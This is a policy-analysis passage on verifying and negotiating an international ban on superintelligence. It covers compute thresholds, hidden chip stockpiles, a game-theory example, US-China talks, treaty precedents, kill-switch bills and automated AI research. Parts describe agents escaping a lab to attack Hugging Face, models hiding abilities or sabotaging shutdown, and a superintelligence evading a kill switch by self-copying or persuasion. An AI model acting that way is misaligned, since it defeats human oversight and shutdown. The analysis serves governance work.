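6 × 10¹¹ parameters × 10¹³ tokens = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This much compute is close to the estimated 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. It is six times the MIRI limit but would not trigger the American bill's pause. With today's methods, a model trained with this much compute would not be a superintelligence, but the same arithmetic applies to larger models.

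An H100 can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second at a common level of precision, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁷ and would need 1.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 174 days, to finish. If better methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of nine, the same chips would finish in about 19 days.

The table gives the times for other sites, assuming that speed rises in proportion to the number of chips. The power figures are approximate.

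| H100s | Power | How visible the site is | Time to train | Time after a ninefold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very hard to hide | 1.7 days | 5 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Satellites can usually find it | 17 days | 2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling resembles a hospital's | 174 days | 19 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4.8 years | 193 days |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | Exempt from monitoring under the MIRI draft | 30 years | 3.3 years |

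Before the improvement, a laboratory would need nearly 10,000 chips to finish within three weeks, and a satellite would probably spot the building. Afterward it would need fewer than 1,000, in a building that looked ordinary from above. At MIRI's 2025 figure of roughly $31,000 a chip, the smaller site's chips would cost about $30 million, which many companies and nearly all governments could afford.

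The improvement would also reduce the training run to about 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below MIRI's limit. A model that the agreement had banned would become legal unless the limit was lowered too. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep it there. The laboratory would still need approval for the run, and its new method would have to be on the approved list.

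### How quickly the requirement falls

Estimates of how long a ninefold improvement takes range from about six months to three years.

The MIRI draft assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, which gives two years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the requirement halved every 8.4 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of the rate, including a guess by Amodei, all between roughly threefold and fourfold a year.

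More recent estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho guessed that the requirement falls tenfold each year once later stages of training are included. At that rate, a ninefold improvement takes just under a year. His 80% range runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year, and he acknowledged that his numbers could easily change. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, at which a ninefold improvement would take between six and seven months.

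*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) contains some good news for inspectors. Others had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a tenfold improvement. From other research, they estimated that innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold at that scale, for a total of less than a hundredfold. They found that newer designs are more efficient mainly in large training runs, so somebody with a handful of chips benefits much less than the 22,000-fold estimate suggests. This is less reassuring about the laboratory in the example, because its run is large. Ho calculates from their results that efficiency at 10²³ FLOP improved by a factor of about 2.2 a year, which would still produce a ninefold gain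 in under three years.

A ban would slow these improvements if it stopped the research behind them, as the MIRI draft intends. But no limit on compute is likely to work for ever. Baker and colleagues think verification can only provide time to prepare defences before dangerous abilities spread. This suits a temporary prohibition like the one Hinton endorsed in 2025, as long as scientists use the time well. It is a serious problem for the permanent ban in the American bill, because governments would have to monitor ever smaller amounts of compute and eventually home computers, which even the MIRI team considers morally undesirable.

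### What counting chips misses

A model can become more capable after its main training. The MIRI draft limits further training but not methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged, such as better instructions or more time to work on a problem. These methods let existing chips achieve more. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while its underlying compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so even a perfect register of chips would not have shown much of the growth.

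A ban is harder to verify when models can do AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to check whether somebody is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they thought checks on existing models could wait, because the models of the time did not seem able to help much in building a superintelligence. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, suggests that those checks are now needed. Inspectors would have to look at what people ask models to do, which would be much more intrusive than measuring the size of a training run.

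Developers can also spread training over many sites. Baker and colleagues note that this is becoming more practical, which makes searching for large buildings less useful. Tracking each chip from the factory would still work, because it does not depend on where the chips end up. But tracking would fail if developers learned to train dangerous models on thousands of ordinary gaming computers, which none of the chip-based methods cover. The MIRI draft would therefore ban research into training methods that work outside monitored facilities.

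A secret government project is the most worrying possibility, because a state can hide a building, control its staff and mislead inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined government might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They estimate that roughly a million chips worldwide could remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Most are probably scattered among small owners, but the laboratory in the example needed only 1,000. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the weakest part of the system, but existing proposals concentrate on controlling known facilities and pay much less attention to finding hidden ones.

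The MIRI draft adds to this weakness by allowing lighter checks at sensitive sites, such as military data centres, where foreign inspectors might get less physical access. Governments would probably insist on this, but a military data centre is an obvious place for a secret project.

An agreement might be most vulnerable at the start. If inspectors tracked every new chip, a hidden stockpile could not grow, and AI chips typically last only a few years. But if training became three times as efficient each year, a stockpile that lost half its chips in two years could still train a more capable model at the end of that period than at the start. Tracking chips would gradually reduce the threat from hidden stockpiles only if restrictions on research also limited these efficiency gains.

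Those restrictions are the hardest part to verify. The MIRI team suggests interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. This is conceivable for the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, but much less so for the 70,000 or so people who attend the main AI conferences, or the millions with some knowledge of the field.

A single idea can also greatly reduce the compute needed for training. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut it by a factor of about seven, equivalent to two years of ordinary progress. The MIRI team concedes that work on an entirely different approach to AI might involve only a few people with commonly available hardware. Inspectors might still catch them when they tried to train a large model, but if the new approach needed little compute, there might be no large training run to detect.

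## Would rival countries accept a ban and keep to it?

A determined government could probably hide a project from inspectors, so a ban would last only as long as the leading governments wanted to keep it. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about the risks of AI, but neither had offered to limit what its companies build. Whether they do will depend mainly on how dangerous their leaders think superintelligence is and whether each believes the other would stop.

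### The race argument and Browne's reply

Many opponents of a ban say a country that stops will let China take the lead. Lord Markham, a Conservative peer, made a broader version of this argument in a House of Lords debate on 29 January (Hansard, 2026). He accepted that a risk of about 10% was significant, but he expected whoever built superintelligence first to be "the winner who takes all". He worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building it while a "one-sided moratorium" held back the West. North Korea obtained nuclear weapons even though they require huge facilities that other countries can see, and Markham thought superintelligence would take fewer resources and be easier to hide.

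He underestimates how hard it currently is to train a frontier model, which requires thousands of specialised chips that al-Qaeda lacks, though China has them. He is also arguing against stopping alone. He said that regulation works only if everyone follows it, so his objection has much less force against an agreement that the main rivals have joined.

Des Browne, the former defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state has an interest in anyone developing superintelligence, because nobody could control it and it would strip every state of its sovereignty. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which stays in its silo until somebody fires it, a superintelligence would act on its own, so the government that built it would lose power along with its rivals. Browne concludes that all governments should, in principle, be able to agree on a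 ban.

He also recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the scientists feared the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Nobody has done an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, and Browne says leading scientists see no technical means of controlling it.

Browne's conclusion holds for a government that shares his view of the danger. But a president who thinks his engineers have a 90% chance of keeping control sees a 90% chance of an enormous gain. Browne's argument therefore needs numerical estimates of the risk and the gain.

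### A worked example

In a simple model with invented scores, two countries each choose whether to hold back from building superintelligence or race to build it. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend heavily and neither gains a lasting lead.

Now suppose that any race, whether one country runs it or two, has a probability *q* of ending in a disaster worth −20 to both countries. A country that races alone can then expect:

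4 × (1 − q) − 20 × q = 4 − 24q

If the rival holds back, holding back too is worth 3. It is the better choice when 4 − 24*q* is less than 3, or when *q* is greater than 1/24 (about 4%).

| What the country and its rival do | No risk | 1% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The country races alone | 4 | 3.76 | 1.6 |
| Both race | 1 | 0.79 | −1.1 |
| The country holds back and its rival races | 0 | −0.2 | −2 |

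At a 1% risk, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.79 each instead of the 3 they could have had if neither raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which opponents of a ban usually have in mind.

At a 10% risk, a country that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. But if the rival is racing, the country does better by joining in, which is worth −1.1, than by staying out, which is worth −2. This is true at any risk q below 100%, because joining is worth 1 − 21q and staying out is worth −20q. Two countries could therefore both race even though each would prefer that neither had started. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts.

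The greater the danger, the less a country needs to trust its rival. With these scores, holding back is the better choice if the probability that the rival will also hold back is greater than (1 − q) ÷ 23q. At a 5% risk, a country has to be 83% sure of its rival. At 10% it has to be 39% sure, and at 20% only 17%. Two governments that accepted Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% could therefore reach an agreement without much trust in each other. Verification would raise each side's confidence. It would also reduce the harm from misplaced trust, because a country that caught its rival cheating early could respond before falling far behind.

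The result depends on how much leaders value winning. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, the risk would have to exceed 23% before a country did better by holding back when its rival held back. Trump seems to value winning highly. In September he said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

The American and Chinese governments would also have to agree on how dangerous superintelligence is. If the United States put the risk at 10% and China put it at 1%, China would race to build it, and the United States would race because it expected China to. The scientific consensus that Hinton wants would therefore have to include the scientists who advise China's leaders.

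The example's most questionable assumption is that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose one country racing carries a 10% risk, but two carry a 15% risk because both cut corners. Joining the race is then worth −2.15 and staying out is worth −2, so a country should hold back even if its rival races. Markham would answer that a careful country might win the race and make it safer, much as Amodei says of Anthropic's lead over other companies. The case for one country stopping alone depends on which effect is larger, which nobody knows.

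### What China has said

Chinese officials say they want international rules for AI and human control over it, but they object to plans that would preserve America's lead. Their response to Amodei's essay of 12 September showed both attitudes. Amodei wrote that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China, but warned that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

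The next day, the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to Castillo and Chan. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together.

Both responses objected to a slowdown in which China would also lose access to chips, but neither rejected a slowdown itself. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thought Beijing had an obvious question for Washington: if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

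Some signs suggest that China's concern about AI safety is more than a diplomatic position. The head of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main intelligence agency, has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. An intelligence chief has little reason to call his own country's technology dangerous unless he thinks it might be.

But none of these statements endorses a ban on superintelligence, and calling for international rules is easy while the United States refuses to accept any. China is also behind, so it would benefit if the United States slowed down. Letting foreign inspectors into its data centres would be stronger evidence that China is serious. China also presents itself as a pioneer of open-source AI, but to prevent dangerous models from spreading, it would eventually have to stop its companies from giving away the most capable ones.

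### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards for AI at the White House and that Trump resisted curbs. The official Chinese list of results, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh. The two countries agreed to set up a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

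Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating. For example, if agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in July got out of an American laboratory and into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government. A quick message through the incident channel could prevent retaliation. But the channel would help only if the developer noticed the escape promptly, which OpenAI failed to do in the Hugging Face case.

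The two governments used different names for the subject of their talks. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", following Trump's decision to rename the technology, while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". Diplomats can use different names in press releases, but a treaty to prohibit superintelligence would need a definition that both governments accepted.

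Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Their positions had barely moved. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed on minimum guardrails but does not specify any. It also reports Trump saying that the two leaders had discussed superintelligence but had not discussed its definition, though given how Trump uses the word, he may simply have meant AI.

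In a television interview the next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the most specific result, an agreement between the leaders that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. A little later he said it meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second version is much narrower, because it would allow an autonomous weapon to choose targets once an officer had launched the operation. Voice of America noted that the written statements issued after the talks did not mention the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how it would work.

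Even a firm agreement of this kind would not restrict development. A country could build a superintelligence and still have an officer approve every attack it recommended. But the agreement gives Browne's argument some support. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", presumably because each government wants to control its own forces whatever the other does. Xi had similarly agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The two countries seem able to agree when both can see that losing control would hurt them. Trump has given no sign that he sees superintelligence this way.

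Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the summit left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held its November session. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How far behind is China?

The race argument is strongest when the rival is close, as China is. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated on 3 December 2026 that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Both comparisons leave out the stronger models that leading American companies have not released, so the gap between the two countries' laboratories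 is probably wider.

If the United States stopped for a year and China kept its current pace, China would probably take the lead, but that pace may depend partly on American work. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, or training their own models on the answers of more capable ones. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use the technique, as Castillo and Chan reported. If distillation matters as much as the agencies suggest, Chinese companies would catch up quickly during an American halt, then find it harder to pull ahead because they would have no better model to learn from.

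A ban might suit China better than the slowdown Amodei proposed, which would preserve America's lead. If the limit were the same for everyone, American companies would have to stop there and Chinese companies could catch up. The United States would be giving up more, which may be one reason Xi has been more willing than Trump to discuss rules. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative peer, told the Lords in January that a moratorium was highly desirable but impossible in the short term. According to Hansard, she said the United States would not regulate AI while Trump was in the White House and would probably obstruct others, and his statements in Shenzhen suggest she was right.

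### What chip controls can do

American export controls are the main existing way to slow China's AI development without its consent. The most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which AsiaOne describes as the company's second tier. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, and that China's chips were "probably many years behind". On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

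This could make a real difference. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all of that rented computing power. The company has an interest in making the controls sound harmful, but there would be little reason to evade them if they had no effect.

Controls cannot take back a model that people have downloaded, though, or stop a Chinese researcher from finding a more efficient way to train one. They also give China a reason to make its own chips, and once it can make enough, Washington will lose its leverage. If Bessent is right about the gap, the United States has some years to trade access to chips for something more durable.

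One possible trade would let Chinese companies buy better chips if they installed them in data centres that international inspectors could monitor. That would answer Lee's question about what cooperation would look like and make joining an agreement more attractive than staying out. But China could accept the chips, expel the inspectors a few years later and be much closer to superintelligence than before. Chips that stopped working without regular approval from the inspectors would reduce that risk, but engineers would first have to make the mechanism secure against a government trying to bypass it.

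The Trump administration does not appear to be considering such a trade. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Export controls used this way may give the United States time, but they make it harder to persuade China that a safety agreement is not another attempt to hold it back.

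### Britain's G20 year

Britain will have its best opportunity to promote an agreement in 2027, when it chairs the G20. The G20 includes both the United States and China, unlike the G7 or the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Burnham will host the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027 and has promised to push for major safeguards before then, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026).

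The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so Trump could block any text he disliked, or sign it and ignore it. An agreement that relied on tracking chips would also need Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML. Taiwan is not a G20 member, and the Netherlands is represented only through the European Union.

The summit may also come too late. The warnings Amodei and Hinton gave in September 2026 covered at most the next year, and that year will be over before the leaders meet in Manchester. Burnham would need to get officials from Washington and Beijing to agree on most of the text by the summer.

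Britain could help most by getting the United States and China to assess the risk together. In the January debate, Baroness Lloyd, for the government, named the United States, the European Union, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore as members of the testing network that the AI Security Institute coordinates, but did not name China. If Chinese and American scientists ran the same tests and reached the same conclusions, their leaders would be less likely to hold the very different estimates of risk that make restraint impossible in the worked example.

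Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home first, then build a coalition of states to ban it globally. A British ban would do little to sway the two leading powers, since neither fears losing the race to Britain. It could still serve as a trial, giving other governments a definition and an inspection system to copy if they worked. It might also test the sincerity of people who say they would stop if others did. According to two peers quoted in Hansard, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in Davos in January that he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed.

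### What would happen to countries that stayed out?

ControlAI's British draft relies on persuading other countries to take part. Section 32 would require the government to seek an agreement that other countries could join later. The agreement would have to allow its members to take measures, alone or together, to induce outsiders to join. The draft does not specify these measures, which could range from offering access to medical AI to refusing to sell chips.

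Section 33 would require the government to convene or co-host at least one international meeting of ministers in each half of the year. Section 35 would require it to report to Parliament annually on its efforts to negotiate a treaty, and to set out its negotiating objectives and the forums it might use in the first report. These duties would make it difficult for a reluctant government to ignore the treaty, but ministers could fulfil them all without making any progress towards one.

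The draft is meant to bring in rival countries, but it never mentions China. It names the Five Eyes as governments that Britain must work with and leaves ministers to decide which other countries to approach. It also gives these duties to the home secretary, although the Foreign Office normally negotiates treaties. Parliament could easily correct both problems.

MIRI's 2025 draft agreement starts with the United States and China. Members would already be tracking their chips, so they would be well placed to keep them from countries outside the agreement. If a wealthy state with cheap electricity refused to join and invited AI companies to move there, it could offer them buildings and power, but nearly all its new chips would have to come from members. Withholding chips would work well against most countries, but badly against China if it stayed out, because it has its own chip industry.

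If economic pressure failed, members could resort to the military operations that MIRI envisages. The UN Charter allows a country to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The United States and China could vote together to authorise an attack on a data centre in a small state, but each could veto an attack on itself. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could also cause the sort of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent. The threat of force is therefore credible mainly against weak states, which are the least likely to build superintelligence, and the agreement would depend on the United States and China choosing to comply.

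### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear arms control shows that enemies can make agreements. Lord Hunt, the Labour peer who opened the January debate, recalled that countries agreed a nuclear treaty in the 1980s, when the Cold War threatened annihilation. He was probably referring to the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating.

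Markham cited nuclear weapons to make the opposite point, saying that they spread in spite of every obstacle, but they have spread less than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and more than 60 years later only nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which forbids most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, is part of the reason.

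That record would not be good enough for superintelligence. The world has survived nine nuclear powers because each can deter the others and controls its own weapons. If Hinton and Browne are right, a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so a ban that stopped all but one country would have failed. The 1968 treaty also let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to restrain the countries leading in AI first. And by 1968 the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do, while the danger from superintelligence is still a prediction.

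Superintelligence should be easier to ban than nuclear weapons in one respect, because if Browne is right, it would not protect the country that owns it. North Korea was willing to become poor and isolated to get nuclear weapons because they do offer that protection. But this difference makes a ban easier only if governments believe it before they build superintelligence.

### Chemical weapons

Hinton prefers the comparison with chemical weapons. Baroness Foster told the Lords that in a BBC interview in January he had cited the international ban on them as a template for action on AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and Hunt pointed out that more than 98% of countries have ratified it. By 2023, under international inspection, its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

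The convention also shows how a ban can deal with materials that have legitimate uses. It prohibits toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so a city may buy chlorine to clean its water but an army may not use it as a weapon. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, the kind of inducement that the British draft leaves undefined.

This test of purpose would not work for superintelligence. Engineers at a water plant can control their chlorine, but Hinton warns that superintelligence might take control even from people who built it to cure diseases. Chemical weapons were also easier to give up because soldiers could protect themselves with masks and suits, the great powers had more effective weapons, and no general thought that keeping mustard gas would let his country dominate the world.

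Not all members have complied with the convention, either. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later found that its air force had carried out further chemical attacks. Those attacks killed many people, but the convention survived and other countries could still respond. If a violation produced a superintelligence that no one could control, governments might be unable to respond.

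### The ozone layer and human embryos

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as proof that countries can act quickly against a universal threat. He told the Lords that every country had signed it within two years, though universal ratification took until 2009. The protocol succeeded because it restricted trade with countries that stayed out and helped poorer members pay for the change. Manufacturers could also switch to substitutes that cooled refrigerators just as well. General AI below the level of superintelligence might be a good enough substitute for many commercial purposes, but it would not satisfy a government that wanted military supremacy.

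The limit on embryo research is the best precedent for banning something before it exists. In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos in a laboratory. According to Hunt, nobody at the time could keep them alive for more than two days. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. Hunt credited it with giving Britain a competitive advantage, because clear rules reassured the public and allowed research and fertility treatment to develop. He thought Britain could gain in the same way by leading on superintelligence.

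The 14-day rule barely restricted scientists for three decades. In 2016 researchers kept embryos alive for nearly two weeks, and some soon asked for a longer limit. In 2021 the main international society for stem cell research removed work beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited experiments. A ban on superintelligence would likely face the same pressure much sooner, because companies are already spending billions to build what it would forbid.

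The embryo rule also sets a clear limit in days, which any inspector can check, and nobody has found a similarly clear limit for superintelligence. Countries were free to set different limits because an experiment in one laboratory did not endanger people elsewhere. Most importantly, no government believed that a rival would gain power over it by growing embryos past 14 days.

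## What has been proposed short of a ban?

A worldwide ban would need rival governments to agree on what superintelligence is and to trust each other not to build it. Three other proposals from the autumn of 2026 are less demanding and would not make it illegal to build superintelligence. Hinton commented on one, a bill to let the American government shut down dangerous AI. He put his name to the other two, a paper about AI that does AI research and a letter asking for an international body on containment.

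### The kill switch bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wrote the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require developers of advanced AI to install an emergency control, according to Mark (2026), in *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*. The News International instead describes the bill as letting the government shut down any system that looked dangerous. Both descriptions could be right if developers had to install the control and officials could order them to use it.

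On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). This procedure skips the usual debate and vote, but it fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*).

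Senators never voted on the bill, so nobody knows how many would have supported it. The day before, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected no progress on Kennedy's bill, on Sanders's ban or on a separate safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley.

Paul argued that Congress needs more facts before it writes rules that affect the whole economy. He asked whether every search engine and tool for prescribing drugs would need a shutdown switch. Kennedy had four companies in mind (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) and thought Congress was too lazy to pass anything broader.

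A similar House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, answers much of Paul's objection. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, according to the Lieu office's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Under the bill, the secretary of homeland security could order a developer to slow or shut down a system capable of catastrophic harm, after first consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

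Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the House bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of compute at American cloud prices. If an H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, that is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or six times the level at which the Sanders-Casar bill would pause development. Few makers of search engines or prescription tools train models that large, but many build products on another company's large model. A shutdown order would stop those products too, so officials might hesitate to give one.

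Because of the revenue threshold, a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing until it had built a superintelligence would apparently not have to install a switch.

Developers would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered, but less than 2% of what Google's parent company takes in each day.

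The developer would also have to report certain incidents within 15 days, including unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and any case in which a model hides an ability from monitoring or sabotages a lawful instruction to shut down. Fifteen days is a long time in an emergency, and the delay would be longer if the period began only when a company noticed the incident. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice what its agents were doing in July, so the government might then hear of a similar escape about four weeks after it began. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI is developing automatic shut-off systems, which could act much sooner than an official.

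Hinton told CNN that week that a kill switch would not work in the long run. This follows from his argument about subgoals, because a system much more intelligent than people would probably find a way to prevent a shutdown, by hiding its intentions, copying itself to computers its developer doesn't control, or persuading whoever holds the switch not to use it. Open-weight models present a simpler version of the problem, because a developer cannot shut down a copy that someone else has downloaded.

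His comment is not an argument against passing the bill now, because today's most capable closed models run mostly in data centres whose owners can cut the power, and a switch that works for a few years is better than none. The duty to report sabotaged shutdowns would also provide evidence about his prediction, at least while developers could still detect the sabotage.

A shutdown power avoids the hardest problem with a ban, which is defining superintelligence. Officials would still have to recognise a dangerous system before it did serious harm, which is also the main weakness of the powers the British Commons committee wanted. Unlike the ban, the idea has Republican sponsors, but it has not passed. Senators were also discussing a "duty of care" bill that would require developers to avoid catastrophic risks and let federal authorities ask a court to stop a dangerous model. The Senate's bipartisan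 talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In late November Lieu, by then the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, was still trying to pass shutdown powers before the new Congress met in January (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*).

### The paper on automated AI research

On 28 September Hinton and more than 20 other researchers warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress take months or less. The other authors included Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who is also a vice president of AI research at Meta. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*. Chan, Winter and colleagues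 (2026), in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, make the argument in roughly these steps:

1. AI systems are rapidly taking over the work of AI research and development.
2. Only thousands of people do this research at the frontier today. If AI could do all of it, developers could run enough copies to add the equivalent of millions more.
3. These systems would help to build better successors, which would enlarge the effective workforce again.
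4. This feedback could be strong enough to overcome the usual obstacles, and progress would accelerate dramatically.

The evidence for the first step comes mostly from the companies. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. AI wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely finish research tasks that would take its staff days.

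These figures describe AI's share of the work, not how much faster the company moves. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, a project would take 74% as long, so progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90%, progress would be ten times as fast. The speedup therefore depends most on the tasks that are hardest to automate. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This is higher than 1.35, presumably because AI also speeds up work that people supervise closely.

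The authors acknowledge that the second step is an extrapolation. They tentatively suggest that by the middle of 2028, AI could carry out research projects that last months.

The last two steps depend on whether improvements in AI make further improvements easier or harder to find. Suppose AIs doing research take six months to double the efficiency of their own software, so that the same chips can run twice as many of them. If the extra AIs make each doubling take 30% less time than the one before, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, take about 19 months. If good ideas instead become scarce and each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, the same improvement takes 13 years.

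In the fast case, the tenth doubling would take about a week, but training a large model takes much longer. Unless developers found improvements that did not require a new training run, progress would slow down before it got that far. The authors accept this. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that they consider an explosion far from certain and name several things that could prevent it, including long training runs, limited compute and diminishing returns.

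It may be impossible to find out in advance who is right. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. The experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle the disagreement, which is a problem for a government that wants to wait for proof.

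Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to start by finding out what is happening inside the companies. Auditors would work there, much as Amodei has proposed. Companies would also have to report how much of their research is done by AI, how quickly their models are improving and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions.

They also want governments to be able to slow or stop the process. Their suggestions include safety requirements for continued development, a limit on how fast capabilities can grow, and a way to shut down dangerous research experiments. AI research would take place in secure environments, such as networks with no internet connection. Governments would prepare international agreements to slow progress if necessary, and would develop the tools to verify them before the agreements are needed. They also call for emergency plans for cyberattacks, biological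 incidents, mass unemployment and loss of control.

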